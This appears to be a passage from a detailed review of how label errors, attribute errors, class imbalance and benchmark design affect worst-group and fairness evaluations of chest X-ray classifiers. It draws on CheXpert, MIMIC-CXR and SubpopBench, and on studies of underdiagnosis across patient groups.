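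Disagreement among radiologists also limits how reliable their labels are. If five radiologists split three to two over an image, another equally good radiologist has only about a 60% chance of siding with the majority. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 CheXpert X-rays by comparing three radiologists with the majority view of five others. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time when all five agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five split three to two.

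Including uncertain images in an overall score also hides differences in skill. For support devices, the radiologists' F1 score was more than 22 points higher than those of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 on images where all five radiologists agreed. On images where they split three to two, the general-purpose models did slightly better than the radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, which requires several readings of every test image.

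### Errors that fall on one group

If wrong labels are more common in one group than another, they can create a gap in scores even when a model treats both groups equally well. Suppose "No Finding" is right for 80% of the younger patients who have that label and 50% of the older ones. A model that read every X-ray correctly would score 80% on these younger patients and 50% on the older ones, so it would seem to fail older patients.

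Zhang and colleagues found that their models ranked X-rays least accurately for the oldest patients, who also had the worst labels. They suggest that label errors may partly explain the lower accuracy. But older patients often have several conditions, which makes their X-rays harder for models and their reports harder to label.

Mottez and colleagues concluded that label noise is probably not a major cause of differences between groups. They broke down the average disagreement of about 9% among their eight radiologists by patient group:

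| Patients | Average disagreement |
|---|---|
| Men | 9.3% |
| Women | 9.6% |
| Under 70 | 8.8% |
| 70 or over | 10.0% |
| White | 9.6% |
| Asian | 8.7% |

The rates are similar, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The published group counts cover 327 patients, 51 of them Asian, and there is no figure for Black patients. The study also measured disagreement between people looking at images, whereas a program extracts the training labels from reports. Comparing the eight radiologists with each other also cannot reveal errors they all make, such as missing the same disease in the same patients.

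Errors in the training labels can also make the model worse, because it learns to repeat them. To repeat them for only one group, it must be able to distinguish that group from the others. Suppose doctors missed 25% of ill patients in group B and none in group A. For a kind of image where 60% of patients are truly ill, 60% of the images will be labelled "ill" in group A, but only 45% in group B. A model that can distinguish the groups learns both rates. With a decision threshold of 50%, it classifies these patients as ill in group A and healthy in group B. If the groups are equally large and the model can't distinguish them, it learns the average, 52.5%, and classifies all these patients as ill.

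Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested this idea on skin photographs, eye photographs and chest X-rays in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. For each of eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all twenty on original labels. They also trained networks to recognise the groups. The AUROC of these networks ranged from 0.64 for sex in eye photographs to 0.99 for sex in MIMIC-CXR, and was at least 0.92 for age, race and sex in both X-ray collections.

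The wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy in either group when the AUROC for recognising the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy fell in the mislabelled group, and it fell further as the groups became easier to tell apart. The other group was mostly unaffected, though it also lost accuracy when the attribute was sex in MIMIC-CXR. A model trained on chest X-rays can therefore learn to underdiagnose one group of patients in particular.

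### Wrong labels in validation and test data

A model trained on wrong labels may still rank patients well, in which case the harm depends on how researchers set the decision threshold. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, using networks that classified breast tissue in mammograms as dense or less dense. They grouped the images by the maker of the X-ray machine, and the networks could tell these groups apart perfectly. For comparison, they also divided the images at random into three groups that no network could tell apart.

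In each experiment, they chose one group and relabelled as less dense the images of 30% of its patients in the second-highest of four density categories. They then set the threshold so that the network called 10% of less dense validation images dense, once using correct validation labels and once using labels with the same errors as the training data. The table shows the share of the mislabelled group's dense images that the network found, always judged by correct test labels.

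| Mislabelled group | Share of all images | No wrong labels | Correct validation labels | Wrong validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| One random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

The two small groups did badly even with correct validation labels, because the network had learned the labelling errors for those machines and the threshold depended mainly on the other images. For Hologic, nearly all the harm came from the threshold. When the network correctly called a mislabelled image dense, this counted as a false alarm. Keeping false alarms at 10% then required a much higher threshold, at which the network missed almost half of the dense images. With the random groups, wrong validation labels lowered the result by eight or nine points in each third, so comparing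 the groups would not have revealed the drop.

Both teams could measure the harm only because they tested on labels without the added errors. If the test labels have the same errors as the training labels, the better model can get the lower score. For example, in an invented group of 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, 30 of the ill ones are labeled "healthy". Model A classifies every patient correctly. Model B has learned the errors and classifies those 30 as healthy.

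| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Measured accuracy, label "ill" | 70 of 70 (100%) | 70 of 70 (100%) |
| Measured accuracy, label "healthy" | 100 of 130 (77%) | 130 of 130 (100%) |

Model B gets a perfect worst-group accuracy (WGA) even though it misses 30% of the ill patients. In SubpopBench's versions of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the same kind of program produced the training, validation and test labels, so the benchmark can't reveal when a model repeats the program's errors.

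Hospital records allow a partial check of the labels. Zhang and colleagues linked 42,877 MIMIC-CXR images to the patients' hospital stays and compared patients whose images their model gave the same probability of "No Finding". Judged by the original labels, these probabilities were about equally reliable for all groups. But at the same probability, patients of "Other" ethnicity died in hospital more often and had longer stays. The model may therefore perform worse for these patients than the labels suggest. The differences could also have causes that an X-ray doesn't show, such as other illnesses or differences in care.

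### Errors in the recorded attribute

Errors in group labels put examples in the wrong group even when their diagnosis is right. MIMIC-IV, the source of race labels for MIMIC-CXR, can list a different race for the same patient at different admissions. Zhang and colleagues describe race as self-reported in both X-ray collections, but entries could still be missing or recorded wrongly by staff.

The category "Other", which covers 38% of images in Zhang and colleagues' version of CheXpert, may include many patients whose race the hospital didn't record. In Mottez and colleagues' version, Asian patients contributed about one image for every five from White patients. At that ratio, Asian patients would account for 11 of the 38 percentage points. The other 27 points, more than a quarter of all images, would come from patients who are Hispanic, of another race or of unknown race.

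As with the "blond men" in CelebA, mislabeled members of a large group can make up a noticeable share of a small one. CheXpert has about ten times as many images from White patients as from Black patients. If staff wrongly recorded 1% of the White patients as Black, their images would make up about a tenth of the recorded Black group. A model with a true accuracy of 60% for Black patients and 80% for White patients would then score about 62% on that group. Random errors in the attribute therefore tend to bring the groups' scores closer together and raise the lowest one.

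Wrong group labels can also weaken training methods that use groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) put between 1% and 50% of training examples in the wrong group. They used four semi-synthetic datasets, including a version of CheXpert with fluid around the lungs as the label and a pacemaker as the attribute. GroupDRO and resampling got worse once more than 10% of examples were misgrouped, but they still did better than ERM.

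The table gives the lower of the accuracies for the two values of a second attribute, which was sex in CheXpert. The figures are averages over the four datasets and, except for ERM, over the two methods.

| Training | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% |
| Correct groups | 77.9% |
| 50% of examples in the wrong group | 74.1% |
| Completely random groups | 69.3% |

The methods still helped when half the examples were in the wrong group. Labels that are wrong 50% of the time still contain useful information, because random assignment among four equally likely groups would be wrong about 75% of the time.

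The result may be too optimistic for hospital data. In these datasets, 87.5% of the training examples followed the spurious correlation, so there was a strong correlation to correct. The errors were also random, whereas real errors can be concentrated in the group that matters most. For example, the automatic method for labelling support devices seems to have put more than half of the pneumothorax patients without a device in the wrong group. Alloula and colleagues also kept the test group labels correct, so the experiment doesn't show how group-label noise distorts a published WGA.

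### Relabelled test sets

Radiologists have checked several small samples from the two X-ray collections:

| Source | Sample | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Irvin and colleagues | 1,000 CheXpert reports | 2 |
| Irvin and colleagues | 200 CheXpert examinations, for validation | 3 |
| Irvin and colleagues | 500 CheXpert examinations, for testing | 5 |
| Johnson and colleagues | 687 MIMIC-CXR reports | 1 |
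| Zhang and colleagues | 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports with the label "No Finding" | 1 |
| Rafferty and Rajan | 120 images from each collection | 2 |

The 500 CheXpert examinations are the best of these for testing models, because five radiologists looked at the actual images, but they are far too few for twelve groups. If the mix of patients matches the whole collection, about 27 of the examinations are of Black patients, and about three of those are "No Finding". Dividing those three by sex would leave one or two in each group.

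A more useful set would concentrate on the rare groups. In SubpopBench's version of CheXpert, the smallest group is almost certainly Black patients of one sex with the label "No Finding". Radiologists would have to read all of the roughly 900 test images from Black patients of that sex, not just the 100 or so in the group, because some images labeled abnormal are actually clear and belong in the group too. That is still fewer than the 1,200 reports that one radiologist read for Zhang and colleagues.

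## Do the benchmarks agree on which methods work?

The best method on one benchmark can be among the worst on another. Bell and colleagues compared the worst-group scores that Yang and colleagues had published for 19 methods when the attributes were known. Last-layer retraining had the highest score on Waterbirds (91.0%) but the second-lowest on NICO++ (23.7%), which contains photos of objects in settings such as grass, water or dim light. Across all 19 methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

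CheXpert agrees better with some of the other benchmarks. Its correlation coefficients, calculated from the same published scores, are 0.79 with MIMIC-CXR, 0.78 with CelebA and 0.51 with Waterbirds, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The coefficient for the two X-ray datasets falls to 0.66 without LfF, a method that did very badly on both. The best method also differed, with a form of classifier retraining first on CheXpert, GroupDRO on MIMIC-CXR and last-layer retraining on CelebA.

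### Gains by kind of shift

Yang and colleagues trained a network's feature-learning layers and its final classifier separately to find out which part benefits from balanced data. They trained each part on the data as it was, on a balanced sample, or with more weight on rare examples. They averaged the results over datasets with the same main kind of shift. The table shows the change in WGA from ERM, in percentage points.

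| Main shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute values missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Retraining the classifier helps when the network has learned useful features but combines them badly. It can't add features the network never learned, which may be why it did nothing for attribute imbalance. The two X-ray datasets fit this pattern. In the setting without attributes, classifier retraining gained 33 points on CheXpert, where one label is rare, but lost half a point on MIMIC-CXR, where the only listed shift is attribute imbalance.

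The size of the gain on MIMICNotes is uncertain because the paper's summary and detailed results disagree, as they do for CXRMultisite. Classifier retraining raised WGA from 80.4% to 83.4% according to the summary, but from 24.2% to 73.1% according to the detailed results. The detailed figures are more believable because they give ERM an average accuracy across the two labels of 62.4%, and WGA can't be higher than this average. Balancing the labels therefore probably matters far more on MIMICNotes than the summary suggests.

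Some rankings stay the same when the network changes. Yang and colleagues tested three methods with 11 combinations of network type and pretraining. On CheXpert without attributes, last-layer retraining beat JTT and JTT beat ERM all 11 times. On NICO++, last-layer retraining ranked anywhere from first to last. Even on CheXpert, the size of the gain is less stable than the order, because ERM's WGA varied from 40.4% to 59.2%. A new method can look much better or worse depending on which ERM model its designers compare it with.

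### Why medical fairness studies find smaller gains

Two large studies of medical data found little difference between ordinary training (ERM) and its alternatives. In one of them, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used electronic patient records to predict death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. They compared ERM with several methods designed to improve predictions for the worst-off group. With few exceptions, no method did better for each patient group than ERM trained on all the data. They suggest that further improvement may require more data on these patients, or information that predicts the outcome better.

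Zong and colleagues reached a similar result with medical images in MEDFAIR. None of the methods they tested made models significantly fairer than ERM did, on data like the training set or on data from elsewhere, but the rule for selecting a model could make a significant difference.

These results seem to conflict with gains of more than 30 points on CheXpert. But both studies group patients by attribute alone, so each group contains patients with and without the disease, and MEDFAIR's main score is AUROC. The CheXpert results of Yang and colleagues look much the same when judged by AUROC:

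| Method | WGA | AUROC | "No Finding" predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7% | 0.854 | 42.3% |
| Focal loss | 42.1% | 0.865 | 44.7% |
| Classifier retraining | 74.6% | 0.861 | 28.7% |
| GroupDRO | 74.7% | 0.862 | 28.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 75.8% | 0.860 | 28.6% |

All five methods rank X-rays about equally well. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly, has the highest AUROC but almost the lowest WGA. The large gains in WGA must therefore come mainly from a shift in the predicted probabilities, which moves more images above the decision threshold for "No Finding".

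Changing ERM's threshold would probably have a similar effect. If the model's scores for the two labels follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.854 allows an accuracy of about 77% on both labels, and 0.862 allows about 78%. SubpopBench's 20 methods don't include ERM with a tuned threshold, but it would be a better baseline than ERM with the usual threshold.

The shift also increases the number of abnormal images called clear. ERM's average accuracy and its accuracy on each label imply that it makes this error on about 7% of the abnormal CheXpert images, while GroupDRO does so on about 21%. Yang and colleagues found that methods with a higher WGA tended to have a lower worst-class precision, which is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right, taken for the class where that share is lowest. Ranking the methods by this precision would put some of the best methods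 by WGA near the bottom.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues proposed three tests to decide which benchmarks are suitable for comparing methods that correct spurious correlations:

1. **ERM must fail on some group.** They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups. It is 31.5 points on CheXpert but only 0.7 on ImageNetBG, a set of object photographs with altered backgrounds.
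2. **Methods must get different scores.** The standard deviation of WGA across methods is 22.9 points on CheXpert, the highest of any benchmark in the study, and 2.2 on ImageNetBG.
3. **Similar benchmarks must rank methods alike.** For each benchmark, they measure how quickly agreement with the others falls as the benchmarks become less similar. The result is 0.33 for CheXpert, 0.41 for Waterbirds and −0.04 for MultiNLI.

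CheXpert passes all three tests, ImageNetBG fails all three, and MultiNLI fails the third. The study didn't include the other clinical datasets in SubpopBench. The tests have no fixed pass marks, and some decisions are close. For example, a set of animal and plant photographs passes the second test with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, while ImageNetBG fails it with 2.2.

A benchmark can pass the first two tests without any spurious correlation. A model that called every CheXpert image abnormal would score 100% in six groups and 0% in the other six, so the standard deviation across groups would be 50 points. Methods that balance the labels would then score very differently from methods that don't. The third test has to distinguish this case from a real spurious correlation, so it depends on how the researchers measure similarity.

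### The measure K

Bell and colleagues measure similarity with a statistic, K, that compares two versions of the same network. One has ordinary training. The other has training in which each example's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its group. Then

K = log[P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ordinary model)].

For example, if the ordinary model gives the correct label a probability of 20% and the reweighted model gives it 77%, the natural logarithm of 0.77/0.20 is 1.35, which matches the published K for CheXpert. This comparison holds only if the published values are averages per image, as their small size suggests.

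K is meant to reflect how strongly the attribute and label are correlated, how easily the model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the label. A measure such as Cramér's V reflects only the correlation. On Waterbirds, K rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. K was nearly the same when they used GroupDRO instead of reweighting.

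These experiments are good evidence that K responds to spurious correlations, but K may also respond to class imbalance. Race and sex are almost uncorrelated with the label in CheXpert, yet its K is slightly higher than Waterbirds' K of 1.32. One likely reason is that weighting the groups equally also weights the labels equally. This is an inference from the formula, and Bell and colleagues don't discuss it.

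Class imbalance alone could be enough to produce the published value of 1.35. About 10% of CheXpert images have the label "No Finding", so balancing the labels multiplies the odds of that label by nine. Suppose the ordinary model gives a clear X-ray a one-in-six chance of being clear (odds of 1 to 5). Balancing changes the odds to 9 to 5, a probability of 64%. The natural logarithm of 0.643/0.167 is 1.35, and neither model in this example uses race or sex. The one-in-six starting point was chosen to match the published value, but it is plausible for a model that gets most images in its worst group wrong.

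The other benchmarks offer a rough check. A larger class gap means that the labels are more uneven.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Cramér's V | Class gap | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Image | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2.39 |
| CheXpert | Image | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| Waterbirds | Image | 0.87 | 0.54 | 1.32 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Image | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| NICO++ | Image | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.47 |
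| CivilComments | Text | 0.19 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI | Text | 0.25 | 0.001 | −0.15 |

Every benchmark with a large class gap has a K of at least 1, and every benchmark with a small one has a K below 0.2. The correlation between attribute and label doesn't separate the two groups. For example, MetaShift has a higher Cramér's V than CelebA but a much lower K. K depends on the network, so its values can't be compared between image and text benchmarks, but the pattern holds within each type.

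The set of animal and plant photographs seems to count against this explanation. It has exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds, and so the same class imbalance, but its K is only 0.22. Its attribute is whether the picture comes from Asia or Europe, which a network can hardly recognise, so most of the K for Waterbirds must come from its backgrounds. But animals are easy to tell from plants, and balancing the labels barely changes the prediction when an image leaves little doubt about its label. X-rays leave much more doubt, so the same imbalance can have a larger effect on them.

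SubpopBench's reweighting results provide a more direct test, because Yang and colleagues weighted by label alone when they had no attributes and by group when they did:

| Dataset | ERM | Weighted by label | Weighted by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 69.6% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.9% | 86.9% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 67.0% | 71.6% |

On CheXpert, balancing the labels accounts for 32 of the 34 points gained. The last two points could come from model selection, since the researchers used test scores to choose the group-weighted models. Choosing ERM models the same way raised ERM's CheXpert score to 50.2%. On CelebA and Waterbirds, by contrast, most of the gain required the attributes.

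On MIMIC-CXR, using the attributes helped but balancing the labels didn't. GroupDRO reached 74.4%, compared with 68.9% for ERM models selected the same way. Race and sex are more strongly related to "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR than in CheXpert, so it may be the better of the two for testing methods that balance demographic groups, even though all the methods perform similarly on it without attributes.

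Researchers could use K to separate the two explanations by comparing the group-weighted model with a label-weighted model instead of an ordinary one. K should then be close to zero on CheXpert but stay well above zero on Waterbirds.

The rankings give another reason for doubt. In the scores published by Yang and colleagues, those on CheXpert agree more with those on CelebA than with those on Waterbirds, even though CheXpert's K is almost identical to that of Waterbirds and far from that of CelebA. CheXpert's class gap, however, is closer to CelebA's. This is only one comparison, and Bell and colleagues used their own training runs for the third test, but it fits the view that class imbalance strongly influences these rankings.

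### Which groups should a method balance?

A method that uses attributes also needs the right ones, as Alloula and colleagues showed with their semi-synthetic datasets. They modelled these datasets on the finding that chest drains explain much of the gap in pneumothorax recognition between male and female patients. The CheXpert version has 3,225 images, with fluid around the lungs as the label and a pacemaker as the spurious attribute.

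The training images were selected so that patients with fluid usually had a pacemaker and patients without fluid usually had none. This pattern held in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the images of the other. In the test set, fluid, sex and pacemakers were unrelated. ERM's accuracy was 89.8% on validation images with the same correlation as the training set, but 65.9% on the test images.

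On the validation images, accuracy also differed between the sexes by 11.6 points. Balancing the training data by sex would change nothing, because the data already had equal numbers of each sex and, within each sex, equal numbers with and without fluid. The model could still use the pacemaker as a shortcut just as easily.

The table shows how each balancing method changes the training data. Fluid, sex and pacemaker make eight combinations. Each percentage applies to two of them, one with fluid and one without.

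| Combination | Original, or balanced by sex | Balanced by pacemaker and label | Balanced by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sex, pacemaker matches label | 23.75% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| First sex, pacemaker doesn't match | 1.25% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Second sex, pacemaker matches label | 20.0% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Second sex, pacemaker doesn't match | 5.0% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Divergence from the test set | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

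The last row is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If p(c) is the weighted share of training images with combination c, the published values match

D = Σ (1/8)·ln[(1/8) / p(c)],

summed over the eight combinations, although the paper writes the two distributions in the opposite order. For the original data,

D = ¼·[ln(0.125/0.2375) + ln(0.125/0.0125) + ln(0.125/0.2) + ln(0.125/0.05)] = 0.527.

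Balancing by pacemaker and label removes the overall correlation, but not the correlation within each sex. The pacemaker still matches the label in 73% of the weighted images of the first sex, but now in only 36% of those of the second. Defining the groups by sex as well removes this difference.

Alloula and colleagues ran the same experiment on coloured digits, CelebA and online comments, with other attributes in place of sex and pacemakers. The table shows the results averaged over the four datasets and over GroupDRO and resampling. The last two columns compare the two values of the attribute that replaces sex.

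| Training groups (CheXpert version) | Divergence | Lowest accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 0.527 | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and label | 0.527 | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker | 0.527 | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and label | 0.113 | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, sex and label | 0 | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing by sex didn't help the worse-off sex, but balancing by pacemaker and label did. Balancing by pacemaker alone also failed, because pacemakers were already balanced overall and the problem was their correlation with the label. Across groupings, lower divergence was strongly associated with higher test AUROC.

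The averages make the effect on CheXpert look larger than it was. The row labels in the paper's detailed results don't match its averages, so the CheXpert figures here come from matching rows by their values. Accuracy for whichever sex scored lower was 63.3% with ERM. Balancing by pacemaker and label raised it to 69.8% with GroupDRO and 65.5% with resampling. The gap between the sexes stayed at 5.1 points with GroupDRO and rose to 6.5 with resampling. The smaller average gap comes largely from the coloured digits, where GroupDRO cut the gap from 19.4 points to 2.2.

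The experiment still implies that, in SubpopBench, balancing CheXpert by race, sex and label could leave a correlation between devices and disease almost unchanged. A gap between two groups of patients is a reason to look for its cause, but it doesn't show that those are the groups to balance.

Including every available attribute doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it can make model selection harder. When Alloula and colleagues used validation groups to choose JTT models on CheXpert, the AUROC was 0.79 with the four groups defined by pacemaker and label, but 0.68 with all eight groups, lower than ERM's 0.74. An unnecessary attribute may do little harm in training, since splitting the training groups at random into smaller ones made no significant difference to GroupDRO or resampling.

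### Choosing a method

Methods published in 2026 don't share a standard clinical test. Gourabathina and colleagues test MARLA on SubpopBench's version of CheXpert, Nadir and colleagues test SpurCon on skin lesions and a version of CheXpert grouped by support devices, and Mu and Chen test CAST on discharge notes. Even the CheXpert scores of MARLA and SpurCon aren't comparable, because they come from different tasks. *ProME* and other new papers report results on CelebA and CivilComments.

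Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that did best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of the new dataset. They tested this rule by treating each of eight datasets in turn as new, and compared it with two simpler rules. One chooses the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was always GroupDRO. The other chooses the method with the best average over only the benchmarks that pass their tests, which was always resampling.

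Matching by K to the closest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. But its average WGA over all eight was 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for always using GroupDRO and 72.3% for always using resampling. On CheXpert, the three rules led to scores of 71.8%, 74.2% and 74.0%. That range amounts to about two images in the smallest test group, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer any of these rules for X-rays.

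A hospital can learn more from a few checks on its own data. If one label is rare, the first step is to tune ERM's decision threshold, which needs no new training and may achieve most of what the leading methods achieve on CheXpert. If the model still does badly on one group, the next step is to look for an attribute correlated with the label, such as a device or a scanner. If there is one, benchmarks with a similar correlation are relevant, and GroupDRO, group reweighting and last-layer retraining have often done much better than ERM on them. If there isn't, and the model ranks patients in that group poorly, the hospital can't find a reliable remedy in these rankings and may need more or better data on those patients.

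## Can the results support claims about fairness to patients?

The best-known fairness claim about chest X-ray models comes from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which concluded that standard models selectively miss disease in under-served patients. The evidence is error rates by patient group, much like the accuracies in a worst-group benchmark.

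### The underdiagnosis study

The researchers trained a standard image network separately on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and also on all three combined (707,626 images). No patient appeared in both the training and test data. They used the decision threshold with the best F1 score for all patients.

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the model labels "No Finding". This is one minus the model's accuracy on ill patients, so a benchmark such as SubpopBench contains the same information. The table shows which patients had the highest rates. Only MIMIC-CXR included race and insurance.

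| Collection | Sex | Age | Race and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Women | Under 20 | Black, Hispanic, Medicaid |
| CheXpert | Women | 20–40 | – |
| ChestX-ray14 | Men | Over 80 | – |
| All three | Women | Under 20 | – |

Medicaid is the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. Groups defined by a combination of attributes often had even higher rates. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women.

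ChestX-ray14 is the exception, perhaps because it comes from a research hospital that admits patients only if they have an illness under study there. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also mention that the test set had only 37 "No Finding" images from patients over 80. That small number makes the estimate of false alarms less precise, but it doesn't affect the estimate of underdiagnosis, which depends on the number of ill patients.

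Groups with high underdiagnosis rates usually had low rates of false alarms, in which the model calls a healthy patient ill. The researchers argue that random errors would have raised both rates, so the model must be especially prone to calling ill patients in some groups healthy.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment can't show why the rates differ. The groups may differ in characteristics such as age, or in how common disease is. In both cases, the same appearance on an image can still mean the same thing in every patient, and researchers can correct the gap by resampling, reweighting or changing thresholds. But if doctors miss disease more often in one group, more of that group's labels are wrong, and the best remedy is to relabel the images.

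Disease rates differ by age. Among White women in CheXpert, 15% of those under 40 have the label "No Finding", compared with 7% of those over 40. For Black women, the figures are 21% and 9%.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model ranks X-rays equally well at all ages, with the AUROC of 0.854 that ERM reached on CheXpert, and that its scores for healthy and ill patients follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that it can tell a patient's age from the image and correctly takes into account how common clear X-rays are at that age. If it wrongly clears 15% of ill White women over 40, the same threshold gives these results:

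| White women | Ill patients called healthy | Healthy patients called ill | Share of "healthy" calls that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 15% | 32% | 75% |
| Under 40 | 32% | 15% | 68% |

The underdiagnosis rate doubles and the false alarm rate falls by half, although the model ranks X-rays equally well in both groups. The two error rates move in opposite directions, which rules out random noise but not a difference in disease rates.

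Differences in disease rates don't fully explain the gaps in underdiagnosis, however. About 10% of both men and women in CheXpert have the label "No Finding", yet women had the higher underdiagnosis rate. Women and men may still differ in age, in which diseases they have, or in how often they have chest drains.

Bernhardt and colleagues also point out that the test labels share any bias in the training labels. An unfair model may therefore show no gap in performance between groups, and a fair model may show one because it recognises disease that the doctors missed.

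That second possibility fits the published results poorly. If a fair model called these mislabelled patients ill, its answers would count as false alarms, so under-served groups would have more false alarms than others, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that they had fewer. Their results could still come from a model that learned biased labels, a difference in disease rates, or both.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, raised a related objection in the same journal. The journal also published a reply to both comments. The original study had already defended equal underdiagnosis rates as a goal, on the grounds that a group whose patients the model misses more often is at a disadvantage, even if this happens because disease is rarer in that group.

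This is a good argument about harm, but it doesn't identify the cause. It also depends on which error matters most. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated the share of "No Finding" predictions that were wrong, it tended to be lower for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones, the reverse of the underdiagnosis rates. The last column of the table above shows the same reversal. If disease rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can equalise this share, the underdiagnosis rate and the false alarm rate at once.

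### Would the best possible model score equally?

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) considered an ideal model, one that gives each patient the true probability of disease given everything in its input. Such a model usually has different error rates in different groups.

When the disease affects the input, as it does with X-rays, a model's error rates among ill patients and among healthy patients should each be equal across groups if two conditions hold. First, the X-rays of ill patients must have the same distribution in every group, and so must those of healthy patients, though the disease may be more common in some groups than in others. Second, the model must not receive the patient's group as an extra input.

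X-rays don't meet this condition, since Gichoya and colleagues' networks could recognise race even among images labelled "No Finding". Even a model that used the images perfectly could therefore have unequal error rates between racial groups.

The mix of diseases also matters. In this invented example, a model is equally good at finding each disease in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
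| Fluid around the lungs | 720 of 800 found (90%) | 360 of 400 found (90%) |
| Lung lesion | 120 of 200 found (60%) | 360 of 600 found (60%) |
| All ill patients | 840 of 1,000 found (84%) | 720 of 1,000 found (72%) |

Group B scores 12 points lower only because more of its patients have the disease that is harder to find. Something like this may happen in practice. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that lung lesions were more common among the patients their models missed than among ill patients in general, and that fluid around the lungs was less common.

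Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding weighted comparisons to the ordinary ones. If both groups in the example are weighted to have equal numbers of each disease, both score 75%. The unweighted gap is still real, because the model misses more patients in group B. But the way to close it is to detect lung lesions better, and balancing the groups in training might not help.

Another check is whether patients to whom the model gives the same probability of disease are equally likely to be ill, whichever group they belong to. An ideal model that can identify a patient's group passes this check in all the situations that Pfohl and colleagues consider, as long as the data represent the patients of interest.

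### Who gets into the dataset?

Hospital collections contain only patients for whom a doctor ordered an X-ray. Suppose the two diseases in the example are equally common among ill people in both groups. If everyone had an X-ray, the model would find 75% of the ill patients in each group. Now suppose doctors order X-rays for every ill patient except two thirds of those in group B with a lung lesion. Lesions then make up only a quarter of the disease in group B's X-rays, and the group's score rises to 82.5%, compared with 75% for group A. The model appears to work better for group B, even though that group received worse care. If the missing patients had fluid around the lungs instead, group B's score would fall below group A's.

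The ideal model's predictions remain valid outside the dataset if selection depends only on the patient's group or only on the model's inputs. If selection also depends on the disease, the predictions may be wrong for the wider population, and researchers can't detect this from the dataset alone.

Missing records are another source of selection in MIMIC-CXR. According to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, about 100,000 of its X-rays lack race and insurance data because the hospital collected this information only for patients admitted to intensive care. A comparison by race that drops these images leaves out many of the patients who went only to the emergency department.

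### Comparisons with similar patients

Several studies have tried to make the groups more alike before comparing them. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) resampled CheXpert test images to correct for differences in race, age and disease rates. They compared an ordinary network trained on CheXpert with classifiers built on a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States.

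Each model's threshold was set to give a 20% false positive rate across all patients. Each group's score was its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. With the foundation model, the score for "No Finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups, and the score for fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. The ordinary network had smaller gaps and did better overall.

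Gaps between groups can remain after correction for age and disease rates because the groups could still differ in how severe their disease was or how many patients had chest drains. But both models had the same test images, so the images alone can't explain why one model's gaps were larger.

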